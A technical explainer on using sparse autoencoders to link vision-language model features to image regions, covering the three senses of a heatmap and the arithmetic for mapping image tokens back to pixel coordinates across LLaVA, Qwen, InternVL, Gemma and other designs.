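# Sparse autoencoders in vision-language models: linking features to image regions

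## Image tokens, sparse autoencoders and three meanings of "this feature is about that region"

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It represents each small part of an image as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. Most of the individual numbers mean little to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Some features respond to things with everyday names, such as cats, brick or the colour green. To show what a feature responds to, researchers usually overlay the image with a heatmap of where the feature is active.

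Someone looking at such a heatmap might easily say "this feature is about that region". This statement can mean that the feature is active in that region, that the pixels there made it active, or that the model uses the feature when it answers a question about what is there. Distinguishing these claims requires some knowledge of how the model processes an image.

### From photograph to answer

Suppose someone gives LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, a photograph of a cat on a sofa and asks what the animal is lying on. The photograph first goes to the vision encoder of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The encoder is a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design. The encoder cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch's pixel values into a list, multiplies the list by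 a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives HW/P² patches. LLaVA-1.5 uses images of 336 by 336 pixels and 14-pixel patches, which gives 576. The encoder's vector for a patch is called a patch token. One extra vector, the class token, belongs to no patch and serves as a summary of the whole image.

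The patch tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. In the first, self-attention, every position compares its own vector with the vectors at the other positions, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds to itself a weighted mixture of what the others hold. Nothing in the encoder limits this mixture to neighbours, so a patch in the top left corner can take in information from the bottom right at the very first layer. The second step is a small network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that works on each position alone. Both steps add their output to the running vector instead of replacing it:

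$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

Here MSA is self-attention, LN is a rescaling step and ℓ counts the layers. The running vector is called the residual stream. After twenty layers, the vector that initially encoded the cat's ear is still at the ear's position in the sequence, but it may contain information from anywhere in the image, which causes most of the problems with heatmaps.

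The projector then fits the encoder's output to the language model. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a single learned matrix as the projector for the original LLaVA. Multiplying a patch vector by this matrix gives it the same length as the vectors the language model uses for words. They first trained the matrix alone, with the encoder and the language model frozen, and then trained it together with the language model. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer network for LLaVA-1.5. Both projectors turn each patch token into one vector, and these vectors are the image tokens.

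The image tokens enter the language model in a row, often with text before and after them, as described in *LLaVA-Mini* (2025), a paper on compressing image tokens. For the cat photograph, the sequence is a few text tokens, then 576 image tokens, then the question. The language model, which has 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version, also applies self-attention, but each position takes in only itself and earlier positions. A question that follows the image therefore cannot alter the image tokens, so information must flow from them to the later text positions. At the last position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, outputs one ("sofa"), appends it to the sequence and repeats.

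*LRCP* (2026), a paper on discarding surplus image tokens, describes this chain of encoder, projector and language model as the design of most current vision-language models. The one-to-one match between patches and image tokens is less common. *Visual Funnel* (2025) contrasts LLaVA-1.5 with InstructBLIP, whose projector compresses the image into the outputs of 32 learned queries. None of these outputs corresponds to a particular patch, so there is no obvious grid on which to draw a heatmap.

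### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The simplest way to read an activation vector, one coordinate (or neuron) at a time, tends to fail because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

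A common hypothesis about the cause is superposition, the starting point for *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A network can represent more than d concepts by letting their directions overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once. Under this hypothesis, the natural unit is a direction that involves many neurons. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by writing an activation h as approximately zD. Here D is a dictionary of c unit-length directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other, with c much larger than d, and z has at most k nonzero entries, with k much smaller than c.

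An SAE tries to recover both the dictionary and the sparse code z. In the standard form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out for language models, an encoder computes the code and a decoder rebuilds the vector from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

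The vector x is the activation at one token. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the b terms are learned offsets, and each column of the decoder matrix is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the sum of the feature values times a constant λ, pushes most of them to zero. Gao and colleagues preferred a variant called TopK, which keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty:

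$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

In a toy example, a patch token has only two coordinates and the dictionary holds four features: fur (1, 0), grass (−1, 0), edge (0, 1) and shadow (0, −1). The encoder uses the same four directions, and all offsets are zero. A patch on the cat's flank has the activation x = (2, 0.3). Multiplying x by each direction gives 2, −2, 0.3 and −0.3. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, which leaves fur at 2 and edge at 0.3, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0.3) exactly. With λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.23, all of it from the penalty. Lowering the two values to 1.95 and 0.25 would reduce the loss to 0.225 but make the reconstruction slightly wrong. Gao and colleagues cite this bias toward small values as a drawback of the penalty. TopK with k = 1 would keep fur at 2, drop edge, and leave a squared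 error of 0.09.

In the same toy case, the first coordinate is a polysemantic neuron because it responds to two unrelated things. Fur raises it and grass lowers it, although each has its own feature. Real dictionaries are much larger and less neatly arranged. The main SAE that Zhang and colleagues trained inside LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a later LLaVA model, has 131,072 features and keeps 256 of them at each token.

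Cunningham and colleagues tested how interpretable SAE features are by having a language model describe each feature from text samples where it was active, then use the description to predict the feature's values on other samples. They scored each feature by the correlation between the predicted and actual values. In a small text-only model, SAE features scored well above single neurons, random directions and two classical decompositions, but this advantage shrank in deeper layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. Scores also varied between features, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five in the dictionary for one early layer. These results are decent evidence that SAE features are interpretable in language models, but only a reason for optimism about image tokens.

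Images pose an added difficulty because several properties occupy the same pixels. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two features of a vision encoder that activate on nearly the same regions of the same images, although one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is. A heatmap can therefore correctly show where a feature activates without showing what it represents there.

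To draw the heatmap, a researcher runs the SAE on every image token, collects one feature's value at each, and puts the values back on the image grid. The SAE works on one token at a time, so its only information about which tokens are neighbours is whatever their vectors already carry. Mencattini and colleagues prove that shuffling the tokens shuffles the codes in the same way and leaves the training loss unchanged.

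### Three claims behind one heatmap

In the heatmap for the cat photograph, a feature labeled "cat" is active on the image tokens over the cat and zero everywhere else.

The *firing location* is the set of tokens where the feature's value is above zero. Finding it takes only one run of the model and the SAE, and it is the only one of the three meanings that the heatmap shows directly.

The *evidence region* is the set of pixels that cause the feature to be active. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, define it for one feature k in one image I as a map of scores,

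$$\mathrm{iERF}_k(I) = \{(p,\, A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\}$$

where A is the share of the feature's value that an attribution method credits to pixel or patch p. A cruder check conveys the idea. Grey out the cat and see whether the feature's value falls, then grey out the sofa instead and see whether it holds.

The *effect region* is the part of the image about which the model's output changes when a researcher changes the feature. Zhang and colleagues measure this change by taking the difference between the logits of the model's answer and a rival answer, setting one feature to zero at one token, and rerunning the rest of the model to see how much the difference changes. If the logit for "cat" is 4 higher than the logit for "dog" before the feature is set to zero and 1 higher afterward, the feature was supporting "cat". This measurement links the feature to only one answer, so to find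 the effect region, a researcher has to ask about several parts of the image and note which answers change.

An example from text shows why the last step needs its own test. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that is active on apostrophes. Removing it lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token more than any other token's score. The feature is active on one token and affects the prediction of the next, which isn't a defect.

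Evidence for one of the three claims does not establish the other two, because each depends on a different part of the computation. The firing location is measured at one layer, the evidence region depends on everything before that layer, and the effect region depends on everything after it. Some invented cases with the cat photograph show how the three regions can differ.

Suppose the "cat" feature is active on a bare stretch of wall above the sofa. Greying out the wall doesn't change the feature's value, but greying out the cat brings it to zero, and setting the feature to zero changes the answer to "what animal is this?". The feature depends on the cat and affects the answer about the cat, but a heatmap of its activation would highlight the wall. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, report a real feature of this kind in a CLIP encoder,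 which they label "despair". It is most active on a patch of background floor, but the pixels that drive it show spilled pills, and it also needs a frowning face in the picture. They checked the first 100 features at each layer by hand and found few such mismatches in the early layers and about 14 at layer 22. They call this sorting subjective, so the rise with depth is more reliable than the exact count.

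In another hypothetical photograph, the cat is hidden under a blanket. The feature fires on the lump in the blanket, and zeroing the feature changes the model's answer to "what is under there?", but the pixels that activate it are those of a food bowl and a scratching post across the room. The firing location and the effect region match, but the evidence region is elsewhere. Someone who tested only the first two would wrongly conclude that the model had recognised a cat from the shape of the lump.

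In another version, the feature fires on a visible cat, and the cat's pixels cause it to fire. Setting the feature to zero doesn't change the model's answer "cat", but it changes the answer about a basket in the corner from "a cat bed" to "a laundry basket", so the effect region is the basket.

The answers may also not change at all, because later layers get what they need from other features or no longer use the image tokens. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) found signs of the second possibility in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. Simple classifiers could read the pictured object's category from the image tokens at layers throughout the language model. Yet when the researchers set all image tokens to zero at some layer after the twelfth, the model's descriptions stayed about as coherent as before. Coherence is a weak test, since a fluent description can still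 be wrong about the photograph. But adding a category's direction to the image tokens also affected the output less at deeper layers, which is consistent with the same explanation. A cat feature in those layers could therefore be active on the cat and caused by it, but have little or no influence on the answer.

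## From a token's position to pixel coordinates

An SAE gives a feature's activation at a token's index in the sequence. To locate that activation on the original image, a researcher has to reverse every preprocessing step. An error here puts the activation on the wrong part of the image, often without any visible sign.

### Running the preprocessing backward

The preprocessing software resizes the image and, if the encoder accepts only one shape, pads or crops it. For some models it also cuts the result into tiles. After the encoder, some models merge neighbouring patches into one image token, and some put marker or separator tokens among the image tokens. The way back goes through these steps in reverse:

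1. Find where the image tokens begin in the sequence, and subtract that position from the token's own.
2. Remove tokens that stand for no part of the image, such as a separator at the end of each row, and renumber the rest from 0. Call the new number i.
3. If the image has several tiles, work out which tile the token belongs to and use its number within that tile.
4. Turn the number into a row and a column. Most models store the grid in raster order, which runs from left to right and then down, like English text. In a grid W tokens wide, the row r is i divided by W, rounded down, and the column c is the remainder.
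5. Multiply the row and column by the token's width. With patches P pixels wide, merged in blocks of m by m, that width is mP.
6. Add the tile's offset, subtract the padding, add back any cropped margin, and divide by the resize factor.

For the left edge of the token, the last two steps are

$$x_{\text{left}} = \frac{c\,mP + t_x - p_x + k_x}{s_x}$$

where t is the distance from the tile's left edge to the left edge of the whole canvas, p is the padding on the left, k is the margin cropped from the left, and s is the number of resized pixels per original pixel. The first three are in resized pixels. Using c + 1 instead of c gives the right edge, and the same formula with r and the vertical offsets gives the top and bottom.

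### A fixed grid, padded or cropped

LLaVA-1.5 has the simplest layout, with a 336-pixel input, 14-pixel patches and no merging, so its 576 tokens form a 24 by 24 grid. Suppose a feature is most active at token 50 for a photograph 1000 pixels wide and 750 high. Since 50 is 2 × 24 + 2, the token is in row 2, column 2, counting from 0. It covers 28 to 42 in both x and y of the encoder's input.

If the software pads the photograph to a square, it adds a band of 125 pixels above and below, then scales the result by 0.336, which makes each band 42 pixels high. In the photograph's coordinates, token 50 runs from 83.3 to 125 horizontally and from (28 − 42)/0.336 = −41.7 to 0 vertically, so it lies entirely in the padding, just above the top edge of the picture. The top three and bottom three rows of tokens are all padding, which leaves 432 tokens for the photograph.

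If the software instead resizes the photograph and crops it to the centre, it shrinks the short side to 336 pixels (a factor of 0.448), which makes the long side 448, and cuts 56 pixels from each end. Token 50 then covers x from (28 + 56)/0.448 = 187.5 to 218.75 and y from 62.5 to 93.75. Every token covers part of the photograph, but the encoder does not receive the outer 125 pixels on the left and right, a quarter of the picture. A plotting script that stretches the 24 by 24 map over the whole photograph would draw token 50 at x 83.3 to 125 and y 62.5 to 93.75, which is wrong in both cases.

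Hugging Face user enhaoz reported in *image processing is different from the github version* that the library's copy of LLaVA-1.5 crops images to a square, while the developers' own code pads them first, and that the two give different answers. This is one user's observation, but according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, matching the original model's logits requires turning padding on with do_pad=True. A methods section that names only "LLaVA-1.5" therefore doesn't give enough information to map a token to pixel coordinates.

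### Tiles and a base image

A 336-pixel input blurs small text and distant objects. To avoid this, LLaVA-NeXT encodes several pieces of the image separately. Hugging Face warns that the number of pieces varies from image to image. The model also receives a base image, a small version of the whole picture.

Suppose the software fits the same photograph to a two-by-two grid of 336-pixel tiles. It resizes the photograph to 672 by 504 pixels and pads it with 84 pixels above and below. The token in row 10, column 2 of the lower right tile then has its left edge at x = (28 + 336)/0.672 = 541.7 and its top edge at y = (140 + 336 − 84)/0.672 = 583.3 on the original photograph. It covers a square about 21 pixels wide, half the width of a token in the padded base image. Assigning it to the upper right tile by mistake would move it up by 500 pixels.

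A researcher can invert the mapping only with the tile layout for that image. They also need to know whether the base image comes before or after the tiles, whether the code removes tokens that show only padding, and whether it stores the tokens tile by tile or reassembles them into one large grid. In a reassembled grid 48 tokens wide, a separator at the end of each row would make every row 49 positions long.

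Each place on the photograph now has a token in the base image and several in the tiles, so a feature has two activation maps, which may differ. Zhang and colleagues ran LLaVA-NeXT with tiles when they trained their SAE, but used only the 576 base-image tokens to find the images and patches where each feature was most active. This avoids the tile arithmetic but could miss features that are active mainly on details too small for the base image.

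### Merged and pooled patches

Most newer models shorten the sequence by combining neighbouring patches. Qwen2.5-VL uses 14-pixel patches and combines each two-by-two block into one image token, so a token covers 28 by 28 pixels of the resized image (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Qwen3-VL combines patches the same way, but its patches are 16 pixels wide, so a token covers 32 by 32 pixels (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

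Both models accept images of varying sizes. The software rounds each side of the image to a multiple of the token width and rescales the image further only if its total size is outside set limits. For Qwen2.5-VL, the 1000 by 750 photograph becomes 1008 by 756, a grid 36 tokens wide and 27 high. Token 50 is in row 1, column 14, and covers about x 389 to 417 and y 28 to 56 of the original. For Qwen3-VL, the photograph becomes 992 by 736, a grid of 31 by 23. Token 50 is in row 1, column 19, and covers about x 613 to 645 and y 33 to 65 of the original. The horizontal and vertical resize factors for Qwen3-VL differ (0.992 and 0.981), so the image's proportions change slightly.

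The Qwen code returns the grid size along with the pixels, but the size is measured in patches. For Qwen2.5-VL it returns 54 rows and 72 columns, so a researcher working with image tokens has to halve both numbers.

Someone who trains an SAE on the encoder's patch tokens, before they merge, also has to account for the order of the patches. The code stores the four patches of each future image token next to each other, not in raster order. Patch 50 is therefore the third patch of block 12, at the lower left, in row 1, column 24 of the patch grid. Reading its index as raster order would place it in row 0, column 50, about 360 pixels too far to the right. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder also uses window attention, in which a patch exchanges information only with others in the same 112-pixel window, and this can put the patches in yet another order. *QwenVLConnector* (2026), a paper on a medical chatbot,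 describes a step that restores the original order of features from the encoder's intermediate blocks before combining them with its output.

Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of the vision encoder to the image tokens in the first three layers of the language model. The additions go to the corresponding existing positions, so they change what an SAE would find there but don't affect the grid or the mapping to pixels.

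InternVL models combine merging with tiles. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) gives the usual arithmetic for such designs: a tile of 448 by 448 pixels yields 32 by 32 patches, and merging them two by two leaves 256 tokens, each 28 pixels wide. If the software uses a grid of four by three tiles, it has to enlarge the photograph to 1792 by 1344 pixels, so each token covers less than 16 pixels of the original in each direction.

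Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, ran 26 Qwen and InternVL models on images from 224 pixels to 8K. As the images grew, the number of image tokens grew substantially for the Qwen models but changed little for InternVL. An InternVL token therefore covers more original pixels in a large photograph than in a small one, so an InternVL heatmap of a large photograph is coarser than the photograph's resolution suggests.

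Gemma 3's tokens are even coarser. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model takes an input of 896 by 896 pixels, divides it into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, and averages these down to a 16 by 16 grid of tokens. Each of the 256 tokens covers 56 by 56 input pixels, or sixteen patches.

In all these models, a researcher can trace a token back to a block of pixels but not to a smaller region within it. The token has one vector for the whole block, and its position doesn't show which of the four or sixteen patches activated the feature.

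### Tokens without a regular grid

In InstructBLIP, a token's image location can't be calculated from its number, because the model's 32 image tokens come from learned queries. Khosla, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *RVLM* that this design makes the number of tokens independent of image size but weakens the link between tokens and locations. When Zhang and colleagues tested their method on InstructBLIP, they dropped the score that compares a feature's active region with an object's outline and kept only the one that compares the feature's description with the images. A researcher could map the attention from each query to the patches, but this would show where the query's information came from in one particular image, which is closer to an evidence region than to a firing location.

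Pruning starts from an ordinary grid and discards tokens that seem unimportant. The remaining tokens still correspond to the same image patches, but their indices in the shortened sequence no longer identify those patches. If the first tokens kept are 3, 50 and 51, token 50 moves to index 1, counting from 0. The mapping therefore needs a saved list of the kept tokens' original indices for each image. If the pruning happens partway through the language model, layers before and after that point need different mappings. The heatmap should show discarded positions as missing, since a zero would mean that the SAE had processed the token and the feature was inactive.

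Other methods merge tokens with similar contents, even from distant parts of the image, so one merged token may represent scattered patches. Khosla and colleagues applied one pruning method (FastV), one merging method (ToMe) and one that does both (VisionZip) to the same model. Scores on general questions about images fell little, but scores for pointing at objects, outlining them and judging depth fell sharply. Losing location information therefore seems to affect the model's own performance as well as the researcher's heatmap.

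Khosla and colleagues built their own model, RVLM, to save tokens without this loss. Before the model runs, a standard algorithm divides the image into connected regions of similar colour. The software assigns each 14×14-pixel patch to the smallest region that covers at least 25% of it or, if no region does, to the one with the largest overlap. It splits any region of more than 16 patches. Each resulting group of patches is represented by one token, so a token covers 1 to 16 patches (196 to 3,136 pixels of the encoder's input), and the shape of that area varies with the group.

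RVLM keeps a table of which patches belong to which token, so each token can be traced back to its exact set of patches. The token's position code isn't enough on its own because it records only the patch nearest the region's centre. The sequence also includes 196 ordinary grid tokens for a low-resolution overview, and these tokens need a separate mapping.

The table helps only if each region is connected. In one experiment, Khosla and colleagues formed the regions with a trained network instead of the colour algorithm. After 1,000 training steps, about 37% of the region tokens in text-heavy images consisted of disconnected pieces. A heatmap of such a token would show the same value in several separate places, although the feature was active only once.

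The table below gives the figures for the 1000 by 750 photograph, using the tile layouts assumed above. The Gemma row applies if the software squeezes the photograph into a square.

| Design | Image tokens | Part of the photograph under one token | Can the mapping be inverted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, padded | 576, of which 432 on the photograph | 41.7 × 41.7 pixels | Yes |
| LLaVA-1.5, cropped | 576 | 31.3 × 31.3 | Yes, for the central 750 × 750 pixels |
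| LLaVA-NeXT, 2 × 2 tiles | 576 base, up to 2,304 in tiles | 20.8 × 20.8 in tiles | Yes, with the tile layout |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 972 | 27.8 × 27.8 | Yes, to a block of four patches |
| Qwen3-VL | 713 | 32.3 × 32.6 | Yes, to a block of four patches |
| InternVL, 4 × 3 tiles | 3,072 in tiles, plus any base image | 15.6 × 15.6 in tiles | Yes, with the tile layout |
| Gemma 3 | 256 | 62.5 × 46.9 | Yes, to a block of sixteen patches |
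| InstructBLIP | 32 | None in particular | No |
| Pruned grid | Varies | Same as before pruning | Only with the list of kept tokens |
| RVLM | Varies | 1 to 16 patches, any connected shape | Yes, with the stored table |

### Smooth heatmaps and drawn masks

Published heatmaps rarely show the square blocks that this arithmetic produces. A common procedure is to arrange the values on the token grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, as *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (Chen, Tan and Shen, 2026) does for attention maps. Each pixel then gets a weighted average of the values at the four nearest token centres, which produces soft edges that seem to follow the shape of an object.

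If a feature has the value 1 at a single token and 0 everywhere else, the data support only a flat square, 31 pixels wide in the cropped LLaVA-1.5 example. Interpolation turns this square into a peak that is twice as wide at its base and fades toward the edges, as if the feature were strongest in the middle of the patch. Outlining everything above 10% of the maximum gives an area 2.7 times that of the token, while a 50% threshold gives only 0.6 times. The peak can lie only at a token's centre, so its position adds no information beyond which token was active. Plotting each token's value as a uniform block avoids these distortions.

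Scaling the grid directly to the photograph's size also assumes that the two cover the same area. This is true for the Qwen models, whose usual preprocessing neither pads nor crops the image, but not for LLaVA-1.5.

Comparing a heatmap with a known object requires the opposite conversion, from pixels to tokens. The researcher resizes and crops the object's mask (an image that marks its pixels) in the same way as the photograph, then decides which tokens count as part of the object. In the cropped example, an object that fills the square from x 200 to 300 and y 200 to 300 touches 16 tokens. Twelve of them are at least half inside the object, and four are completely inside. The 16 tokens cover 56% more area than the object, and the four cover 61% less. The choice of which tokens to count also limits the highest possible IoU score.

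Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, selected every image token that shares at least one pixel with the object, then repeated their tests with the selection shrunk or grown by one token on all sides. In LLaVA-1.5, the original selection averaged 4.9% of the image tokens, compared with 1.8% when shrunk and 9.5% when grown. They then replaced the selected tokens with an average image token and asked the model for a box around the object. Qwen2.5-VL's success rate was 84.5% with no tokens replaced. It did not change when they replaced the shrunken selection, but fell to 19.6% when they replaced the original one. Replacing the same number of random tokens made almost no difference. The two selections differ only in the tokens along the object's edge, so a researcher who selected only the completely covered tokens might have concluded that the object's tokens don't matter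 for finding it.

### Common errors and a test that finds them

Many mapping errors produce a plausible picture. Some models place a marker before the image tokens. If a researcher mistakes it for the first image token, every value moves one column to the right, and the last value in each row moves to the start of the next. The same shift occurs when someone moves from the language model to the CLIP encoder and forgets that the class token comes first there, which puts image token 50 at position 51. Leaving in a separator at the end of each row shifts each row one column further than the row above, so upright objects appear to lean. Swapping rows and columns flips the map about its diagonal. In a square grid, this swap causes no software error, and a centred object still looks roughly right.

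A test with a synthetic image can catch these mistakes before any SAE is involved. The researcher runs the model on a plain grey image with the same dimensions as the photographs, adds a small white square at a known place, runs the model again, and records how much each image token's vector changes. The token that changes most should be the one whose calculated area contains the square. Measuring the change as early as possible, at the projector's output or before, works best because attention spreads it to other tokens in later layers. The test can't show whether a token deep in the model still describes its own patch.

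In the cropped LLaVA-1.5 example, a 20-pixel square with its upper left corner at x 785, y 100 falls inside row 3, column 21, so token 93 should change most. If rows and columns are swapped, the heatmap will instead peak near the lower left corner, around x 234, y 672. A square on the grid's diagonal would not reveal this error, and one in the top row would not reveal leftover separators, so the test needs squares in several positions, including the bottom row. For a tiled model, the square should also move across the boundary between two tiles, and the response should move from the last column of one tile to the first column of the next.

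Moving the square to the far left of the image shows whether the software pads or crops. If it pads, the leftmost column changes at once, but if it crops, nothing should change until the square reaches x = 125. The test is worth repeating after every software update because a single setting can switch LLaVA-1.5 between padding and cropping.

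## Training a sparse autoencoder on image tokens

Mapping a feature to regions of an image requires an activation value for each image token. Not all SAEs produce these values; it depends on which of the model's vectors they were trained on. The training images, the mix of image and text tokens, and the sparsity setting also limit what an SAE's features can represent.

### One value per image or one per patch

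Much of the work on CLIP uses only the class token. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on this token at several depths of a large CLIP encoder, using images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each feature of such an SAE has one value for the whole image. For the cat photograph, a "cat" feature might have the value 6, with no separate values for different parts of the image to lay out on a grid.

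Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained SAEs on the class token of DINOv2, another image encoder, and found a feature that is active on several kinds of whale. The feature has no firing location on the image, but they computed relevancy maps to highlight the parts of a picture responsible for its value. These maps look just like activation maps, but they estimate the evidence region instead of showing where a feature fires.

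For their experiments on LLaVA, Pach and colleagues trained other SAEs on two randomly chosen tokens from each image. These SAEs work on any token, so they could map where a feature is active in an image. However, the researchers set the chosen feature to the same value at every token, so the changes in LLaVA's answers don't link the feature to any particular region.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes PatchSAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on all the tokens of a smaller CLIP encoder. This encoder divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and adds a class token, which gives 197 vectors of 768 numbers each. PatchSAE takes the output of the eleventh of the encoder's twelve layers and has 49,152 features, 64 times the length of each vector. To display a feature, Lim and colleagues multiply each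 patch by the feature's value there, so the patches where it is inactive go dark. In their examples, this leaves only the yellow flowers visible in one photograph, and only the hen in two images of different styles.

Lim and colleagues describe the highlighted patches as the ones that contribute to the concept, but the mask shows only where the feature fires. After eleven layers of attention, the information that made it fire could have come from elsewhere in the image, even if the mask closely fits the hen. They also tested how features affect CLIP's classifications, but this doesn't show what a language model would do with the same patch tokens.

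Their method of summarising the patch values favours large areas. They rank the features in an image by counting the patches where each one exceeds a small threshold, and they choose a feature's example images by averaging its values over each image's patches. Suppose a feature for the bell on the cat's collar has the value 9 on two patches, and a feature for sofa fabric has the value 0.5 on 80. The fabric feature ranks higher by both count and average (0.20 against 0.09). Averaging also means that the example images for the bell feature would tend to be close-ups, even if the feature also responds to small bells.

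### One dictionary for images and text

In the language model's residual stream, image tokens and text tokens are vectors of the same length, so one SAE can encode both. A feature could then be active on a patch of water in a photograph and on the word "lake" in a caption. The text examples where a feature is active help a researcher label its heatmap on the image, provided the feature means the same thing on both kinds of token.

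Rajaram and colleagues examined how often this is true in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. They trained SAEs at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 on ShareGPT4V, a set of 1.2 million captioned images. Each SAE has about 32,000 features, and an average of 5 are active at each token. Training ran for 1.5 billion tokens, in shuffled batches that mixed image and text tokens.

Human raters then examined up to 25 features per layer. They described each feature's image examples and text examples separately, then judged whether the two descriptions matched. Matches became more common in deeper layers of LLaVA-NeXT. Because the raters examined so few features per layer, this trend is more reliable than the share of matches at any one layer. Olson and colleagues also noticed features shared by images and text in LLaVA-1.5, but they call this finding preliminary.

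This trend is a problem for heatmaps. The earlier test with zeroed image tokens suggests that most of the image information has reached the text positions by about layer 12, so features with matching image and text examples are most common in the layers where the image tokens seem to affect the answer least. A heatmap from layer 24 could have a well-supported label but little connection to the model's answer. At layer 8, the image tokens have more influence, but fewer features have text examples that support their labels.

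Rajaram and colleagues also tried to change the model's descriptions by adding a direction to all the image tokens. To compute a direction from images, they averaged the image tokens for each of two ImageNet classes and subtracted one average from the other. When they added a direction toward "pizza" to the tokens of a photograph of hay bales on a farm, the model described a picnic. Directions computed from the class names worked no better than random ones. In the layers where changing the image tokens has an effect, the model may therefore represent a picture of a pizza and the word "pizza" in different directions. Training one dictionary on both image and text tokens doesn't guarantee that they share every feature.

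The dictionary seems to capture the image directions. A weighted sum of 20 SAE features changed the descriptions about as well as the original direction did. Features with positive weights were active on images of the target class, and those with negative weights were active on images of the original class. A heatmap of any one of these features would show only part of what the model represents about the class.

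When the researchers replaced the image tokens with the SAE's reconstructions, accuracy on three sets of questions about images fell only slightly. When they also replaced the text tokens, accuracy dropped almost to chance and the model no longer gave coherent answers. They suspect a mismatch between the training captions and the multiple-choice test questions. The small drop for image tokens is also weaker evidence of good reconstruction in the deeper layers, where the model seems to make little use of image tokens.

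Rajaram and colleagues added small amounts of noise to images, choosing the noise to make the model give a wrong answer. The noise usually changed hundreds of SAE features, and those that changed most had no apparent connection to the wrong answer. A few heatmaps would therefore not explain the model's mistakes on images like these.

### "Left of" and "on the left"

A feature can also represent a relation between two objects, which has no obvious place on a heatmap. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, looked for such features by following a dictionary from a text-only model to a vision-language model. They started with existing SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and continued training them on LLaVA-More, which joins that language model to a CLIP encoder. The data were 50,000 pairs of images and questions. Each feature keeps its number during this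 training, so the researchers could measure how far its direction had turned:

$$c_f = \cos\left(W^{\mathrm{LLM}}_{\mathrm{dec},f},\; W^{\mathrm{VLM}}_{\mathrm{dec},f}\right)$$

The two vectors are the decoder directions of feature f before and after the extra training. A value near 1 means the direction hardly changed. The researchers selected features that scored in the lowest quarter on this measure and were active when the model answered questions about images. About 5% of the more than one million features across all layers met both conditions.

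They then compared how often each feature was active on questions with words such as "left" or "behind" and on questions in general. They kept the features that were much more active on the spatial questions and stayed active when a neutral request, such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image", replaced the question.

To test whether the model uses these features, Naghashyar and colleagues removed each one's direction v, a vector of length 1, from the residual stream y at every text position:

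$$y \leftarrow y - (y^\top v)\,v$$

Removing a layer 12 feature associated with "left of" lowered accuracy on 210 questions about that relation by about 10 percentage points, or roughly 20 answers. Accuracy on general yes/no questions fell by only 0.4 points. Across the 11 features in the full results, the drop on spatial questions ranged from 6 to 16 points. Removing random features from the same layer changed accuracy by less than 3 points.

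These results are good evidence that the directions affect answers about spatial relations, but the controls could be stronger. The researchers built each set of test questions from the examples that most activated the feature. A random feature may be inactive on those questions, in which case removing it would have little effect. A fairer comparison would remove other features that are active on the same questions. The neutral request also mentions positions, so a feature that responds to any discussion of position could pass the filter.

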